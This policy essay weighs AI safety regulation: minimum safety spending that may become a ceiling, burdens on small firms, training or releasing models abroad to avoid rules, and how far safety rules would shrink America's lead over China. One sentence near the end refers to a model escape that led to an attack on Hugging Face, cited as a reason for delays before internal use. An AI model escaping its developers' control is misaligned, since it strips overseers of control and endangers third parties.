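Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Accidents cost the agencies money, and both they and the developer can pay for extra safety training. In this model, requiring a minimum amount of training never lowers safety. Suppose the agencies and the developer would together provide 100 units of training without a rule. A minimum of 80 for the agencies leaves the total at 100, while a minimum of 120 raises it to 120.

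Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler costs and to the fact that it does not model competition and bargaining directly. The order of events seems particularly important. In the backfiring model, the firms agree on the revenue split before the developer invests, so the developer keeps its share however much work it leaves to the specialist. In Tsoy's paper, the developer invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards, so customers pay less for a model that needs more work. A safety requirement is therefore more likely to backfire under long fixed-price contracts than where customers can renegotiate or switch.

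The two papers agree that developers tend to do too little safety work. The developer may do too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Tsoy finds that competing agencies, by contrast, generally do more than would be most profitable for the industry, because each wants an advantage over the others. In both papers, a moderate minimum safety requirement for the developer can raise the firms' combined profits, but one that is too strict can drive firms out of the market.

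Tsoy considers everyday errors, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. He also assumes perfect enforcement. Therefore, neither paper can show how a minimum safety requirement would affect work on containment or weapons.

### Minimums that become ceilings

A legal minimum can also lead the most careful companies to do less. Suppose there are five developers of equal size, and one spends 15% of its compute on safety while the other four spend 3% each, an average of 5.4%. If the law requires 5% and every developer does exactly that, the average falls to 5%. People might still be safer, because each developer's models are a separate danger and a developer's first spending on safety usually achieves the most. But the industry would lose its most ambitious safety programme, including research that the other four may have relied on.

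If the law requires a company to devote 5% of its resources to safety, a finance director can ask why it is paying for 15%. Managers may also feel that they have done their duty by meeting the minimum. In an experiment in the 1990s, Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. Anthropic reported using about 6% of its research compute for safety, so a 5% minimum on the same measure would let it cut that work by a sixth.

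A safety requirement is probably making matters worse if developers' shares bunch just above the minimum while the highest shares fall. A law can discourage this by making each developer publish its actual share and explain any cut. It can also state that meeting the minimum is no defence in court if a careful company would have done more. Forbidding cuts altogether would be a mistake, because a developer would then hesitate to raise its share in a good year.

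A weak law may also make a stronger one less likely. MichaelDickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, wants an international ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, but considers weaker rules because they may be easier to pass. Legislators who have passed an easy law may then regard the problem as solved. Scheduled increases in the required safety margin would help because they would take effect without another vote.

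### Burdens on smaller firms

A $20 million-a-year compliance programme takes 0.03% of the revenue of a company that earns $60 billion, but 4% for one that earns $500 million. A required month of testing is also harder on a company with only one model to sell. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, has objected to Anthropic's draft bill because of the burden on smaller firms. His objection is weaker against that bill than against many others, because the bill covers only very large companies. But a company that grows just past the bill's size threshold would take on all the duties at once.

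A company that would face new requirements above a threshold has a reason to stay just below it. French firms cluster at 49 employees because many labour rules begin at 50, and AI developers might similarly keep their training runs just under a compute threshold. If they do, or if start-ups begin selling themselves to larger rivals as they approach the threshold, the requirements probably increase too sharply at that point.

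Drafters can phase in duties as a company grows and fund testing through a levy on revenue. They should be more careful about exempting small firms altogether, since a small firm can also train a dangerous model. It would be better to apply the same danger threshold to every firm and have the regulator pay for small firms' tests.

In most versions of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, companies cut fewer corners on safety when they have fewer competitors. But if some left the market, the remaining companies would have more power over prices and the regulator.

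### Moving or releasing elsewhere

A developer can also avoid a rule by training its models somewhere else. Chinese companies have shown that this is practical. They get nearly a quarter of China's AI compute by remotely using chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. An American developer could similarly move a training run from California to Texas, or to another country.

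A safety law could cover a developer and its subsidiaries wherever they train. The developer would then have to move its headquarters to escape the law, which is much harder than renting chips abroad. The United States has taken a similar approach to Chinese companies' remote access to chips. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on where the chips are.

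Releasing a model first in a country without the requirement is easier, and a widening gap between launch dates would be a sign that developers are doing this. If a developer launches in the United States in March and in Europe in June, Europeans wait three months for the product, but an American criminal can use it against a European hospital from the first day. A government with a large market could bar any model released anywhere before its developer finished the required tests. Governments could also accept one another's tests, so that developers wouldn't have to repeat them in each country.

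### The case against any slowing

American safety laws don't bind developers in China. Sacks has said the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. He has also put the lead at three to six months and warned that overregulation could let China take it, according to Zuhair's *Chinese AI Models Trail U.S. by Just 3 to 6 Months*. When the US government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-2026, critics said this hampered American companies just as China was closing the gap, TechCentral.ie reports.

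If AI systems soon do most AI research, the first country to reach that point might quickly extend its lead, so a delay of a few months just beforehand could decide which country leads from then on. If that country were China, an authoritarian government would control the most powerful technology in the world. American caution might not even stop dangerous abilities from spreading, because most leading Chinese developers publish their best models for anyone to download. Rules also tend to accumulate, so a one-month delay this year may become three months by the next election.

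Even Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, accepts a limit on how much it should. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

### How large the lead is

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated how much room that lead leaves. It put Chinese developers about 6–7 months behind, and about 13–14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. Following includes distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), copying proven methods, buying training data after the price has fallen, and stealing secrets.

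The first figure comes largely from Epoch AI, which compares the public release dates of models with similar abilities. ChinaTalk would add about two months to allow for American companies' unreleased models.

The second figure rests on an estimate by the Institute for Progress. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how AI has improved with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates, partly from DeepSeek's published experiments, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The evidence is scarce, and other estimates vary considerably.

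### Compute limits and release delays

A limit on compute for capability research slows the Americans' actual progress. But a developer needs several times as much compute for each further step, so giving some up costs less of the lead than one might expect. Sixteen is four doublings, and if four doublings are worth 13 months, each is worth about 3.25 months. The table below applies this to Anthropic's estimated division of compute, with about 4% for safety and 58% for capability research and internal use. It assumes that other American developers divide their compute in the same way, that Chinese developers change nothing, and that the extra safety compute comes entirely out of capability research:

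| Rule | Share left for capability research | American advantage | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 16 times | 13.0 months |
| Safety rises to 5% | 57% | 15.7 times | 12.9 months |
| Safety rises to 25% | 37% | 10.2 times | 10.9 months |
| The full 70–25–5 split | 5% | 1.4 times | 1.5 months |

A 5% floor would shorten the lead by two or three days and a 25% floor by about two months. The full split would eventually remove nearly all of the lead that compute provides, and Chinese developers could close the remaining gap by following the leaders. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs would reduce the lead considerably but probably not eliminate it. These figures support that conclusion for moderate limits, but not for one as strict as the full split unless it is brief or China slows down too. Scarcer compute might also make developers less careful, as it did in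 the University of Chicago model when the industry had few firms.

A delay before public release works differently, because the developer keeps improving its models while its rivals have less to copy. Suppose an American company would normally release a model in March and Chinese developers would match it in October. If the company holds the model until September, the Chinese developers can't start learning from it until then, and may not match it until the following April. By ChinaTalk's estimate, they would match it on their own in April or May, so holding the model beyond September would delay them almost no further.

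During such a delay, America's position would look worse than it was to anyone judging by published models, because the company's newest work would not be public. The company would lose revenue, though ChinaTalk notes that the money would not necessarily go to Chinese developers.

But this advantage exists only if the company may use the model internally while it waits. A developer that can't use its new model to write code or run experiments makes slower progress, so a delay before internal use reduces the lead, as a compute limit does. This creates a conflict for drafters, because a delay before internal use also protects better against escapes like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

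### What would overturn the estimates

The estimate of 13–14 months is too high if Chinese developers depend less on American work than ChinaTalk believes. VOA reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to design changes and denies that they came from distillation. When K3 appeared in July 2026, a staff writer said in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that it had dispelled the illusion of a growing American lead. If Chinese progress is mostly independent, a release delay will hold China back much less.

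Followers may also find it harder to keep up. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90–99%. If the defences work, the lead should grow towards 13 months. That would leave more room for safety rules, though release delays would then add little. However, resellers still offer Chinese customers access to American models, and a coding model's actions remain visible even when the developer hides its reasoning.

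China's supply of chips is just as uncertain. Smuggling provides another fifth of its compute, according to Mint. By the same arithmetic as before, losing all remote access would add about 1.4 months to the American lead, and losing the smuggled chips as well would add 2.8 months in total. Some effects are already visible. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model, due in November, is late. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing all access to overseas compute could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year.

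Chinese companies may get around the export controls by leasing chips in Japan or Kazakhstan, or by using a stockpile reportedly held in Hong Kong. Developers are also building systems with Huawei's chips, and a consultant quoted by VOA calls 2027 a critical year for showing whether these systems can sustain long training runs. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. If this is right, Washington can't count on tighter controls to make up for time spent on safety.

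Claude Mythos's limited release in April gave Chinese developers less chance to learn from it. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that the think tank IAPS expects a Chinese model to match Mythos in February 2027, about ten months after that release. A much earlier match would suggest that holding models back does little to slow China.

### How much slowing the lead allows

If work on the next model can continue while the current one is tested, a month of testing makes each model one month late, but the delay never grows. The delay accumulates if nobody may start the next model until the test ends. A company that takes four months to build each model would then make four months of progress every five months, losing 2.4 months a year. At that rate, a seven-month lead over China would last just under three years if China kept its present speed. Opponents of slowing are right to worry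 about rules that halt work during tests, but a law can let development continue unless the results are alarming.

China may also slow its own developers. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed releases by three to six months while regulators worked out rules for generative AI. Those rules mostly concern political content, but ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that President Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for a stronger "safety baseline" and that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models. Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy than about reaching AGI. None of this guarantees that China will hold back, and a country can change its aims quickly once a rival seems close to a decisive advantage.

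Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would have too little effect to decide the race and might even help America. The table supports the first claim for a modest floor but not for the full split. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) goes further, arguing that AI's security risks call for stronger rules because countries that drop their safeguards out of fear of one another all end up in more danger.

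Qian doubts that any measured lead would settle the argument. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead America had to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she examined implied that a larger lead was always better. Legislators could prevent this by writing a sufficient lead into the law. They might allow testing delays as long as an independent body put the lead above four months, and require a review if it fell below that. Opponents would then have to argue about a measurement that both sides could check.
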